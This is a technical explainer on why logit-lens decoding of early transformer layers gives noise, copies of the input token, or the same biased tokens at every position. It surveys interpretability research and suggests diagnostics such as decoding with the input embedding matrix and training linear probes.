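# Why vocabulary-space decoding fails in early transformer layers

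## What the logit lens computes and what an early layer contains

The logit lens inspects a language model partway through its computation by applying the model's output stage to an intermediate state. This produces a ranked list of tokens, the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. In late layers, the list usually resembles the model's final prediction. In early layers, it is often noise, a copy of the token at the current position, or the same few tokens everywhere. The explanation depends on what kind of vector the output stage is built for and what kind an early layer supplies.

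### From a token to a prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which are stacks of layers that give, at each token position in a text, a probability for every token that might come next. For example, to process "chord" in the phrase "musical chord into the intensities of its", from a Wikipedia article on the Fourier transform, the model first looks up the token in its input embedding matrix, W_E, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In the largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that nostalgebraist studied, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 coordinates. GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the token's position. The sum, h_0, is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer adds its output to.

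Each layer computes an update from the current state and adds it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

The update F_l has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions (whose states the formula omits for brevity), and a feed-forward network then transforms the state at the current position. Each layer adds its update to the stream without overwriting what is there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this additive structure, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still builds on it.

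After the last layer, L, the model normalizes the state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row gives its token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

### The final normalization

Two kinds of normalization are common. For a single state h, with means taken over its coordinates, they are:

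LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / √(var(h) + ε) + β

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √(mean(h²) + ε)

Here γ is a learned gain with one number per coordinate, β is a learned offset, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ denotes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Training fits γ and β to final states because only those states pass through this step when the model runs normally.

Before the gain and offset are applied, every normalized state with d coordinates has nearly the same length, √d. An early state with small values therefore reaches the unembedding at the same scale as a final one, so having contributions from only a few layers cannot by itself make its readout nearly uniform. Normalization also makes each coordinate's scaled value depend on the others. Under RMSNorm with a gain of one, the state (100, 1, −1, 1) has a root mean square of about 50 and becomes (2, 0.02,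 −0.02, 0.02). The three small coordinates keep their signs but lose nearly all their influence on the scores.

Published versions of the lens handle normalization differently and can give different results for the same state. Nostalgebraist's original plots used states after normalization but before the learned gain. Barez and colleagues write the lens as W_U h_l, without normalization, arguing that for a fixed input most of it folds into the neighbouring weights and the rest is a single scaling factor. For an RMSNorm model, this shorthand ranks tokens correctly if the gain has been folded into W_U, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The probabilities are still wrong, and if the gain is left out, the ranking can change too.

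It is safer to decode hidden states with the same final steps the model uses to produce its output. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a study of counting errors, does this for Qwen3 by applying the final RMSNorm and then the output head. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) adds a useful check that the lens reproduces the model's output distribution exactly at the last layer for every prompt. Some software returns the last hidden state already normalized, and normalizing it again makes this check fail. A lens that fails the check has a bug, so its early-layer readouts can't be used as evidence.

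### What the lens leaves out

Applying the update rule repeatedly gives the final state in terms of any earlier one:

h_L = h_l + [F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))]

The model's true scores are W_U norm(h_L). The logit lens is

LogitLens(h_l) = W_U norm(h_l)

which is the same expression with the bracket set to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it in this way for pre-LayerNorm transformers, by far the more common design, in which each layer normalizes the input to its own update and leaves the stream itself alone.

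In a 48-layer GPT-2, the lens drops four updates at h_44 and forty-four at h_4. These counts are only a rough guide to how much the readout misses, since updates differ in size. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Csordás, Manning and Potts which found that early layers change the state a lot relative to what was there before, while later ones mostly refine it. A readout near the bottom of the stack therefore misses many of the large changes as well as all the refinement.

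Zero is also an arbitrary value to put in the bracket. Belrose and colleagues point out that the later updates may have an average far from zero, and that the network may rely on this average as a constant. In the extreme case, the bracket would be the same vector b for every input. The true scores would then come from h_l + b and the lens scores from h_l. Ignoring normalization, every readout would be missing the same term, W_U b, which raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others regardless of the text. Omitting this constant can therefore make the lens return the same few tokens at every position. Their tuned lens, which applies a trained affine map before the logit lens at each layer, includes a constant term for this reason.

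Nostalgebraist later tried to get usable readouts from GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3 on which the plain lens had failed, by running the last layer on the early state before decoding it. This keeps one of the missing updates. Belrose and colleagues judge the result only partly successful. That is unsurprising for an early layer, because many other updates are still missing and the last layer receives a state unlike any it received in training.

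### From the current token to the next one

Training scores the output at the position of "chord" against the token that follows, "into". The state at that position therefore starts as a description of token t and must end as a prediction of token t+1. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper that introduced another refinement of the lens, a first-layer state contains hardly any information beyond which token it belongs to. Early layers then gather context, including by joining word pieces into whole words (detokenization). A usable guess about the next token may not exist yet at that depth, but the lens still produces a top-ranked token.

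The residual connection also slows the state's shift from representing the current token to predicting the next one. The state at layer l is h_0 plus all the updates so far, so the embedding of "chord" stays in the sum at full weight until a layer's update cancels it or the other updates become larger than it. Lys and colleagues describe this as a structural tension between the residual path, which carries token t forward, and the training objective, which pulls the state towards t+1.

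Whether the lens shows the leftover token depends first on how the model stores its embeddings. A model with tied embeddings uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens (W_U = W_E), while one with untied embeddings learns a separate matrix for each. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 and Gemma tie their embeddings, and Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie them, and those with 8 billion or more do not.

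With tied embeddings, the layer-0 score of each token is roughly the dot product of its vector with the vector for "chord", and "chord" itself usually scores highest. We should therefore expect a tied model's first readouts to match the input tokens. Lys and colleagues tracked the readouts through the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small tied model from Google. At our example position, the top token is "chord" up to layer 9, "chords" at layer 10, "itself" from 11 to 17, and the correct "into" from layer 18 on. The neighbouring "musical" still decodes to "musical" at layer 20. Other positions pass through fragments that seem unrelated to the text, such as "AnchorStyles" and "lenker". By their similarity measures, Gemma switches from input to output at around layer 17, while Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 switch at other depths. In GPT-2, by contrast, nostalgebraist found that early readouts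 almost never look like the input.

Untied embeddings remove the built-in match between a token's input and output vectors. Lopardo and colleagues found that the mean cosine similarity between the two was near zero, at 0.012 in an untied OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. The two sets of vectors are still related, though, and the OLMo figure rises to 0.44 after the best-fitting rotation and to 0.57 after the best unrestricted linear map. The logit lens applies neither, so its layer-0 readout in such a model can be pure noise even though h_0 is, by construction, the embedding of a known token and so identifies that token.

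Tying favors the matrix's output role over its input role. The tied OLMo matrix resembles the untied model's output matrix (0.72 after a linear map) more than its input matrix (0.53). Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the stronger training signal from the output side early in training. The first layers of a tied model therefore start from vectors shaped mainly for prediction, but this is only weak evidence of where those layers write their own results.

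### One space, different directions

Every state from h_0 to h_L has the same number of coordinates, so W_U can multiply any of them. But this does not guarantee that a given direction means the same thing at layer 3 as at layer 40.

Nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its state at each layer before doing anything else and still perform exactly the same computation. No information would be lost, but the logit lens would return nonsense. For example, a quarter turn in two dimensions takes the state (1, 0) to (0, 1). An output row of (1, 0) gives the original state a score of 1 and the rotated state a score of 0. If a later layer turns the state back, the score returns to 1. In a basis mismatch like this, the state holds the information in different directions from those the unembedding reads.

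Only a rotation that differs between layers has this effect. Applying the same rotation to the whole stream and to every matrix that reads or writes it, including W_U, would leave all the readouts unchanged (with the normalization gain folded into the weights). This symmetry gives no reason to expect any coordinate of the stream to matter more than another, but Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that some do, with unusually large values. It tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately, and confidently rules out layer normalization.

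Nostalgebraist gives two reasons why early decoding works at all. A residual layer that learns nothing passes its input through unchanged, so the stream keeps the same directions unless training pushes it to change them. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, also favours many small changes over one large one. A change of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1 if a single layer makes it, but only 0.1 in total if ten layers each make a tenth of it. Both reasons favour smooth change, so neighbouring layers should be readable in much the same way. Over forty layers, though, small changes can add up to a large one, and the training loss doesn't measure whether W_U can decode an intermediate state. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which uses the lens to study how models handle different scripts, therefore analyses only the last ten layers.

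The logit lens can miss information that a state contains. In three of the multimodal models that *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) examined (OmniVinci, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Baichuan-Omni-1.5), the lens found almost no trace of the correct answer at any layer, while linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the states, decoded the signal under study with 83–99% accuracy. A probe's success does not prove that the model uses the information, but it does show that a state can contain information when the lens finds almost none. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports near-zero probability for its target words in layers 0 to 21 of a 28-layer model and concludes that the model has not yet selected a token. That may be right, but the probability would also be near zero if the early layers held the target in directions that W_U does not read. The Jacobian lens, which multiplies the state by the average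 derivative of final-layer states before decoding it, is one attempt to correct for such directions.

Three testable causes could explain why an early layer is unreadable. The state may still mainly describe the input token. A few very large coordinates may dominate the scores or the normalization. The information may also lie in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't read. More than one of these causes can be present in the same layer, and all of them can be absent if the model has not computed the content yet.

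## How to recognise a failed early-layer readout

A failed early readout usually takes one of four forms: unrelated tokens, the token at the current position, the same few tokens at every position, or plausible tokens with a systematic bias. It helps to identify the form before testing any cause, but the usual heatmap is poorly suited to this. *PatchLens* (2026) describes each cell as showing the most probable token at one layer and position, plus a single number such as its probability. This leaves out the rest of the distribution, and a heatmap of one prompt cannot show whether a pattern holds across texts. It is more reliable to apply the lens at every layer to a few thousand positions of ordinary text and compare the results with the model's own output.

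### Unrelated tokens

Some of the early GPT-2 readouts in *interpreting GPT*, such as "Garland", have no visible connection to the text. Others are wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early layer gives "oreceptor", and later layers settle on the correct "oregressive". The right token could still be fifth in a list that starts with "Garland", so a strange top token doesn't show that the readout failed.

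The rank of the model's final top token in the early layer's list is a better guide than how sensible the layer's own top tokens look. In a randomly ordered list, that rank would average about 25,000 for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A median rank of 300 would therefore show that the lens recovers something, even if the layer's top tokens look odd.

Rank ignores how much probability each token gets. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes this into account by comparing two whole distributions. If p_t is the model's final distribution at position t and q_(l,t) is the readout at layer l, then

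KL(p_t ‖ q_(l,t)) = Σ_v p_t(v) log₂ [p_t(v) / q_(l,t)(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is in bits, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. (Software that uses natural logarithms returns nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) A readout that gave all GPT-2 tokens equal probability would score at most log₂ 50,257, or 15.6 bits. A higher score means that the lens confidently backs the wrong tokens, which is worse than having no readout at all. For GPT-2's input embeddings, nostalgebraist found values well above 30, because those vectors decode to the current token with near certainty.

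Both measurements record disagreement with the final output, but the lens does not always cause that disagreement. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 has to predict the second "plasma". The word becomes the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. Since the lens works fairly well on GPT-2, the model probably retrieves the word that late.

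*Density Field State Space Models* (2026) applies the lens to Mamba-2, a language model that is not a transformer but also ends in an output matrix. At layer 3, the readouts include "dust" and "undle", yet a classifier trained on the same states identifies the prompt's category with 94% accuracy. At layer 33, the classifier is only slightly more accurate, at 98%, but the lens now returns "located", "author" and "symbol". The category was therefore available at both layers, but the lens showed it only at layer 33.

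Odd tokens can also come from the tokenizer. *The Latin Substrate* notes that newer tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, split the Devanagari script into pieces smaller than a character, so a correct readout looks like meaningless fragments. The paper's illustration uses the older Llama-2-13B, whose tokenizer keeps Devanagari characters whole. Image inputs are another source of odd tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) finds that logit-lens readouts at image positions often contain unprintable tokens, word fragments, punctuation and unrelated Chinese tokens. It also finds that higher top scores do not reliably indicate more interpretable tokens, so filtering out low-scoring cells will not clean up a heatmap of these readouts.

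### The input token

A readout that repeats the input token is easy to mistake for a successful one, because the token is a real word from the text and often has a high probability. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, the lens gives the input token very high probability at many layers and positions. Low entropy, meaning that probability is concentrated on few tokens, therefore doesn't prove that the lens works.

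The share of positions where the top token equals the input token measures how much of a readout copies the prompt. Ordinary text seldom repeats a token immediately, so this share should be close to zero at the final layer. If it is 60% at layer 5, most of the heatmap there is a copy of the prompt. The layer-0 share is also a useful reference. It should usually be high with tied embeddings and may be near zero with untied ones.

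An exact comparison can miss copies of the input token that differ only in capitals or surrounding spaces. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, linked tokens with similar input embeddings in six open models and found that 26–42% of the links joined such variants. A readout of "Chord" at the position of "chord" should count as a match, so it is best to strip surrounding spaces and ignore case before comparing.

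An early-layer state can still contain information about the input token even if the readout never ranks that token first. In GPT-2, the input token is almost never the top prediction after the first layer, but nostalgebraist found that its rank often stays in the hundreds or thousands, far better than the 25,000 expected by chance. The rank also depends on context: for three commas in the same passage, it changed in clearly different ways across the layers. Plotting the input token's rank beside that of the final answer shows whether one replaces the other or whether both rank poorly for several layers. The input token probably keeps its better-than-chance rank because its embedding stays in the residual sum, but this needs a separate test.

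### The same tokens at every position

In one clear case of failure, the readout returns the same token whatever the input. Commenters on the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* (IOI, indirect object identification, is a common test task) report this result from applying the output matrix directly to the input embeddings of the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. The same method returns the input token in GPT-2.

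One commenter traced this to a large constant in the embeddings. The vectors have an average length of 11.4, and their mean alone has a length of 11. Before subtracting the mean, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings is 0.93; afterwards it is 0.0024. If we write the embedding of token i as c + d_i, where c is the mean, the score of token j for input i (ignoring normalization) is

(c + d_i)·(c + d_j) = c·c + c·d_i + c·d_j + d_i·d_j

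The terms c·c and c·d_i are the same for every candidate j, so they don't affect the ranking. The term c·d_j raises the scores of the same candidates for every input. Only d_i·d_j depends on the match between the two tokens. Based on the reported lengths, d_i has a length of about 3, so a token gains about 9 from matching itself. A candidate whose d_j extends one unit along c gains 11, and can outrank the input token for every input. This is an informal calculation on one small model, but repeating it on another takes only a few lines of code.

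One way to detect a failed readout is to count the distinct top tokens over many positions and compare the number with the final layer's on the same text. If the final layer gives 400 distinct tokens over 2,000 positions and layer 3 gives five, the layer 3 readout hardly depends on the input. It also matters which five tokens appear, because common words such as "the" are a reasonable guess when a model has little information about the context.

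An early-layer readout may have failed if very common tokens dominate it. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) grouped tokens by their frequency in English Wikipedia, where the ten most frequent make up 23–25% of the text. In Pythia-6.9B, these ten made up more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions at the first layer and 33% at the output. Llama-3-8B showed a similar trend. About 80% of Pythia's early predictions from this group changed by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine.

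Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, whose translators are trained to match the model's final output. A translator that extracts nothing from a state does best by giving each token its average probability, which ranks common tokens highest. To try to rule out a bias in the lens, they cut the number of training updates from the corpus's most frequent token by a factor of 1,000. The token still dominated the early layers. This counts against simple overexposure to one token, but it doesn't show whether the state lacked context or held it in a form that the translator could not use.

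The plain logit lens isn't trained to favour common tokens, so the share of common tokens in its output has to be measured for each model. If the repeated tokens are rare, they can't be explained as guesses from corpus statistics, because a sensible guess of that kind wouldn't rank rare tokens first.

Frequent tokens also inflate agreement with the final output. A lens that returned "the" at every position would agree whenever the model's final choice was "the". An early layer's agreement rate therefore means little unless it exceeds the rate from always guessing the model's most common final choice.

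### Plausible tokens with a systematic bias

Some biases can't be detected from a single readout. When Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B a sentiment task, "positive" was on average the leading label until the last layer. If "positive" leads in the middle layers for one film review, it looks like a judgement about the film. The bias becomes visible only across a set of reviews with both labels, because the readout favours "positive" whichever label is correct.

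Belrose and colleagues define a measure of such leanings over the whole vocabulary. First average the model's final probability for each token over all positions in a dataset, which gives the marginal distribution p(v). Then average the lens's probabilities at layer l in the same way to get q_l(v). The marginal bias is the divergence between the two averages:

KL(p ‖ q_l) = Σ_v p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q_l(v)]

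Because the averaging comes first, the measure shows only whether the lens gives each token as much probability overall as the model does, not whether the lens is right at any given position.

For example, take a vocabulary of two tokens that the model uses equally, so p = (0.5, 0.5), and a lens that strongly favours the second, so q = (0.01, 0.99). The neglected token contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01), or 2.82 bits, and the favoured one contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or −0.49 bits. The marginal bias is the sum, about 2.33 bits. Swapping p and q would give only 0.92 bits. The order that Belrose and colleagues chose heavily penalises a lens for neglecting tokens that the model uses.

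In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens has a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This is roughly 600 to 700 times the difference between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models from the same family that differ about 75-fold in size but only by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A bias of 4 to 5 bits means that the lens gives a token between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of its proper probability, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model uses each token.

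Belrose and colleagues draw a further consequence from this. A rational forecaster's probabilities should not move in a direction that others can predict in advance. But anyone who knows the bias of the lens can predict that the tokens it favours will lose probability in later layers. A sequence of biased readouts therefore does not show the model revising its prediction in response to new evidence, even if it looks that way.

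Comparing the marginal bias with the average per-position divergence, which it can never exceed, helps identify how a readout fails. Suppose the model is certain of token A at one position and token B at another, while the lens gives each token a probability of 0.5 at both. The averaged distributions match, so the marginal bias is zero, but the divergence at each position is 1 bit. The lens gets the overall proportions right but doesn't distinguish between the positions. If the marginal bias instead accounts for most of the average divergence, the main fault is a bias shared by all positions, and a constant correction is worth trying early.

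### Failures across model families

Early results made the logit lens look more general than it was. On GPT-2 in 2020, it gave a mixture of nonsense and simple guesses in the first layers and steadily better guesses after that. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried it on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL. Commenters on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* reported that the lens produced extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last in the smallest GPT-Neo, and did only somewhat better on the larger versions. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo both tie their embeddings, so tying alone does not predict whether the lens will work.

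Nostalgebraist's remedy for GPT-Neo, the extended logit lens, keeps the update of the last layer, F_(L−1):

ExtendedLens(h_l) = W_U norm(h_l + F_(L−1)(h_l))

In a 2021 note added to *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist writes that keeping the model's last layer in the decoder "dramatically helps" with some models. But when Belrose and colleagues ran this extended lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B with a passage from the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need*, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Their bias figure of 4 to 5 bits also comes from a lens that keeps the last layer, so the extension leaves a large bias in place.

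Keeping the last layer when decoding is an easy diagnostic to run because it needs no training. If it makes a middle layer readable, that layer held usable content and the plain lens lacked something the last layer supplies. If it changes nothing, the test is inconclusive, because the last layer may not work on a state from so early in the model.

The readout fails in another way on BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M. Belrose and colleagues report that the top token is often the input token in more than half of these models' layers. Looking for the first layer where the right answer appears would not distinguish GPT-Neo from BLOOM, since the answer is absent from the early layers of both. Measuring how often the top token is the input token and counting the distinct top tokens would distinguish them.

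Newer models still have long stretches of layers whose readout is unreadable or undecided. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tests two models released in 2025, checking at each layer whether the model's final top token is among the lens's top three. In Kimi-Audio, the token never appears there before layer 19; agreement then rises sharply at layer 21 and quickly approaches 100%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, agreement reaches 40% in the middle layers and climbs steadily from layer 21. The paper takes this as evidence that deep layers form the information specific to each query. But the Kimi-Audio curve would look the same if that information formed earlier in directions the lens does not read. And if many replies open with the same word, part of Qwen2.5-Omni's 40% could come from the lens guessing that word for every input.

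Hu looked for the layer after which a token's readout stops changing, using six text models with 24 to 36 layers, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B. In most of the models, the readout settles late, which fits the finding in *Semantic Gravity Wells* that the target words appear late. Neither result shows that the early readouts fail, because a readout can settle late even when the earlier ones are sensible guesses.

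### How current papers work around early layers

Many current papers avoid the problem by restricting which readouts they use. *The Latin Substrate* reads only the final ten of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, and counts a token only if it ranks first with a probability above 0.1. These precautions are sensible for a study of late processing. But the paper chose those layers because coherent readouts appeared there in an example, so its results don't show whether earlier layers hold the same content.

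*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) restricts the vocabulary instead of the layers. For multiple-choice questions, it ranks only the four answer options at each layer. This excludes tokens like "Garland", but the four options always get a ranking, even when the hidden state contains no information about them. If an early layer always ranks A first, and the model's final answer is A more often than any other letter, the layer will seem to predict the final answers. Making each letter the final answer equally often fixes this for the winning options, because a layer with a fixed order then gives them an average rank of 2.5. Options that finish second, third or fourth can still show a false pattern unless each letter also finishes in each of those places equally often.

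*Silent Dissent* (2026) searches the full vocabulary for names and other entities, using both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. It takes the first token of each content word in an entity and keeps the best rank. This can detect an entity even when one of its words ranks low, but the best of several ranks tends to be better than a single rank by chance alone. In a random ordering of 128,000 tokens, a single token has an average rank of about 64,000, while the best of three averages about 32,000. The fair comparison is with an unrelated entity that supplies the same number of tokens.

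Another solution is to use the lens only for late layers and a different method for early ones. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied models that miscount the letters in a word. They tracked the gap between the lens's probabilities for the model's wrong answer and the correct one, and drew their conclusions about suppression from the last layers, where the gap widens. For early layers they trained linear probes, which recovered the correct count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers. Using separate methods makes sense because a gap near zero is ambiguous in an early layer. The two answers may be equally likely, or both may have almost no probability because the readout consists of unrelated tokens. Reporting the two probabilities separately, or the ranks of both answers, would distinguish these cases.

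## How to check whether the layer still encodes the input token

The simplest explanation for an unreadable early layer is that it holds no next-token prediction yet. At layer 0, no information about the preceding words has reached the position of "chord", so even a perfect decoder could return only the tokens that usually follow "chord" across all texts.

The first layer may not add much context either. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark point out in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) that Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward network (the MLP) in parallel, so its first MLP also receives only the current token. They deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring ones. This did little harm in the middle layers, but deleting or moving the first layer ruined the output. They infer that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer.

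If this explanation is right, the unreadable state should still identify the input token, even when the logit lens doesn't display it.

### Why a tied model often returns the input token

In a model with tied input and output embeddings, the layer-0 score of token j for input token i is roughly e_i · e_j, where e_i is the embedding of token i. The input token's own score is e_i · e_i, the squared length of its embedding. Unrelated embeddings usually have much smaller dot products with e_i, so the input token usually gets the highest score.

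It doesn't always win, though. Suppose that e_cat = (1, 0) and e_the = (2, 1), and that the input is "cat":

score of "cat" = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

score of "the" = 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2

The lens returns "the", even though the state is exactly the embedding of "cat". RMSNorm with a gain of one doesn't change the order. In general, the input token comes first only if

|e_i| > |e_j| cos θ_ij

for every other token j, where θ_ij is the angle between the two vectors. A long vector that points in roughly the same direction can therefore beat the right one. Cosine similarity ignores length and gives the right answer here: 1 for "cat" and 0.89 for "the".

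Embedding lengths differ in tied models. Lopardo and colleagues plotted them against token frequency for tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the untied version's input matrix, the lengths clustered between about 0.8 and 1.0. In the tied matrix, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in their English sample, then fell for the most common tokens. A fairly common token in a tied model can therefore outscore a rare input token, as "the" does in the example, although the longest vectors may belong to words less common than "the".

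Untied embeddings provide no such built-in match at layer 0. If decoding layer 5 of an untied model returns the input token, the earlier layers have probably added something that raises that token's output score, perhaps because the model is predicting a repetition.

The more orderly early readouts of a tied model don't show that its early states are closer to a prediction. Lopardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B for the same number of steps, then measured how much the lens outputs diverged from each model's final output. At the input layer, the divergence was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 bits for the untied one. The tied model's divergence stayed higher through the early layers, and they found the same pattern when comparing GPT-Neo-2.7B with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B.

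Lopardo and colleagues attribute the gap to the shared matrix's bias towards its output role. They caution that later layers may make up for the difference, and that they had only one training run per setting. The two OLMo runs also used different versions of the training data, and the two Qwen3 models differ in size. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that tying makes early layers easier to decode into next tokens.

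### Decoding the state with the input embedding matrix

To look for the input token in an untied model, we can replace W_U with W_E, the matrix that supplied the token's vector in the first place. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues did this in *From Tokens to Words* (2024), because they wanted to know how a state represents the current word and not the next one. The same idea works as a test of a failed readout:

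1. Save the states at every layer for a few thousand positions of ordinary text.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each state and every row of W_E, and record the rank of the current token.
3. Decode the same states with the normal logit lens, and record the ranks of the current token and of the model's final top token.
4. Plot the median of each rank against depth.

If the embeddings share a large mean, as in the smallest GPT-Neo, it is best to subtract that mean from the rows of W_E, and to subtract each layer's average state from that layer's states. At layer 0, the current token should then rank first under W_E at nearly every position. If it doesn't, the code probably has a bug, or the model adds a position vector that still needs to be subtracted.

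| Current token under W_E | Logit-lens readout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks near the top | Unrelated tokens | The state identifies the token in directions that W_U doesn't read |
| Ranks near the top | The current token | The usual result in a tied model |
| Ranks poorly | The model's final answer, or close to it | A prediction has replaced the token's identity |
| Ranks poorly | Unrelated tokens | The token's identity has faded, or it has moved to other directions |

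In a tied model, the two decodings differ only in how they treat normalization and vector length, so the useful comparison is between the current token's rank and the final answer's rank.

Kaplan and colleagues showed that W_E can decode hidden states far beyond the first few layers. They took words that the tokenizer stores as single tokens and randomly split each into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". They gave the model these pieces after the 100 tokens that preceded the word in the original text, then checked whether the row of W_E closest to the hidden state at the last piece was the one for the whole word. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the success rate began to rise after layer 4, peaked at over 80% at layer 15 and then fell. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed a similar trend.

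The model never received the embedding of "cats" in this experiment, so the match can't be left over from h_0. The layers must have built a vector that resembles the input embedding of the whole word. A state can therefore still resemble an input embedding fifteen layers into an untied model, and we shouldn't expect W_U to decode it.

A layer may still encode the token's identity even if the token ranks poorly under W_E. If the first layer extends the embedding, its output could identify the token just as precisely in new directions. A linear probe trained on the layer's own states avoids this problem by learning whichever directions the layer uses. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained such probes on 428,000 tokens of varied text. For every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, they used separate probes to predict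 the current token, each of the three before it and the next one.

On 273,000 unseen tokens, the Llama-2-7B probes were steadily worse at recovering the current and previous tokens in deeper layers, and better at predicting the next one. The change was gradual, so many layers hold some information about both the current token and the next. Each probe took six to eight hours to train on one graphics card. A probe that distinguishes only a few hundred frequent tokens would take much less compute, and would often be enough to show whether a layer still encodes its input token.

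When the lens does return the input token, we can also find out where its score comes from. Because the state is a sum, the score of token v splits into one term for the embedding and one for each update:

w_v · h_l = w_v · h_0 + w_v · F_0(h_0) + … + w_v · F_(l−1)(h_(l−1))

Here w_v is the token's row of W_U, with the normalization gain folded in. RMSNorm doesn't change the proportions between the contributions of h_0 and the updates. Suppose that "chord" leads "into" by 8 points. If h_0 contributes 10 points to the lead and the updates contribute −2, the updates raise "into" slightly relative to "chord", but the leftover embedding outweighs them. If h_0 contributes 1 point and the updates 7, the layers produced most of the lead. Running this calculation on GPT-2 would show whether the leftover embedding explains why the input token keeps a better-than-chance rank.

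### How word pieces become one word

Tokenizers often split uncommon words into pieces that mean little by themselves. For example, Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model has to combine these pieces, a process called detokenization, before later layers can use the word. This happens at the last piece because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last piece is the first position where the whole word is available.

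Early evidence came from individual neurons. According to Feucht and colleagues, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported early-layer neurons that respond to the last token of multi-token words, famous names and LaTeX commands. One example was "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes on MLP neurons to tell different word sequences apart. In Pythia models, they found neurons that respond to compounds such as "apple developer" and "research.gate". The same neuron could respond to several unrelated compounds, so its activity alone doesn't identify the compound.

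#### Attention brings in the earlier pieces

The last position needs information from the others before it can combine the pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) shows, without running the model on any text, that GPT-2's weights favour this. It splits the first layer's attention score into six terms. One measures how strongly one token's embedding attends to another's, and others depend only on position.

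For the current token "iens", two attention heads (separate units within the attention layer) give their highest token-to-token score to "sap", which would complete "sapiens". For "tarian", one of these heads ranks "Liber" first. The position terms favour nearby tokens regardless of their content, so attention goes mainly to earlier tokens that are both related and close. This explains which tokens receive attention in one layer of one model, but not how the model uses the information.

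Kaplan and colleagues found a matching pattern when running models on text. The last token of a multi-token word attends to the tokens before it more than a single-token word does in layers 1 and 2, and less in later layers.

#### The MLP writes a whole-word representation

Next, the MLP adds a vector for the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues decoded the MLP layers' updates at the word's last piece. For 85% of the words they examined, an update that promoted the whole word appeared before the word could be decoded from the hidden state. They concluded that the model retrieves word representations stored in its MLP weights.

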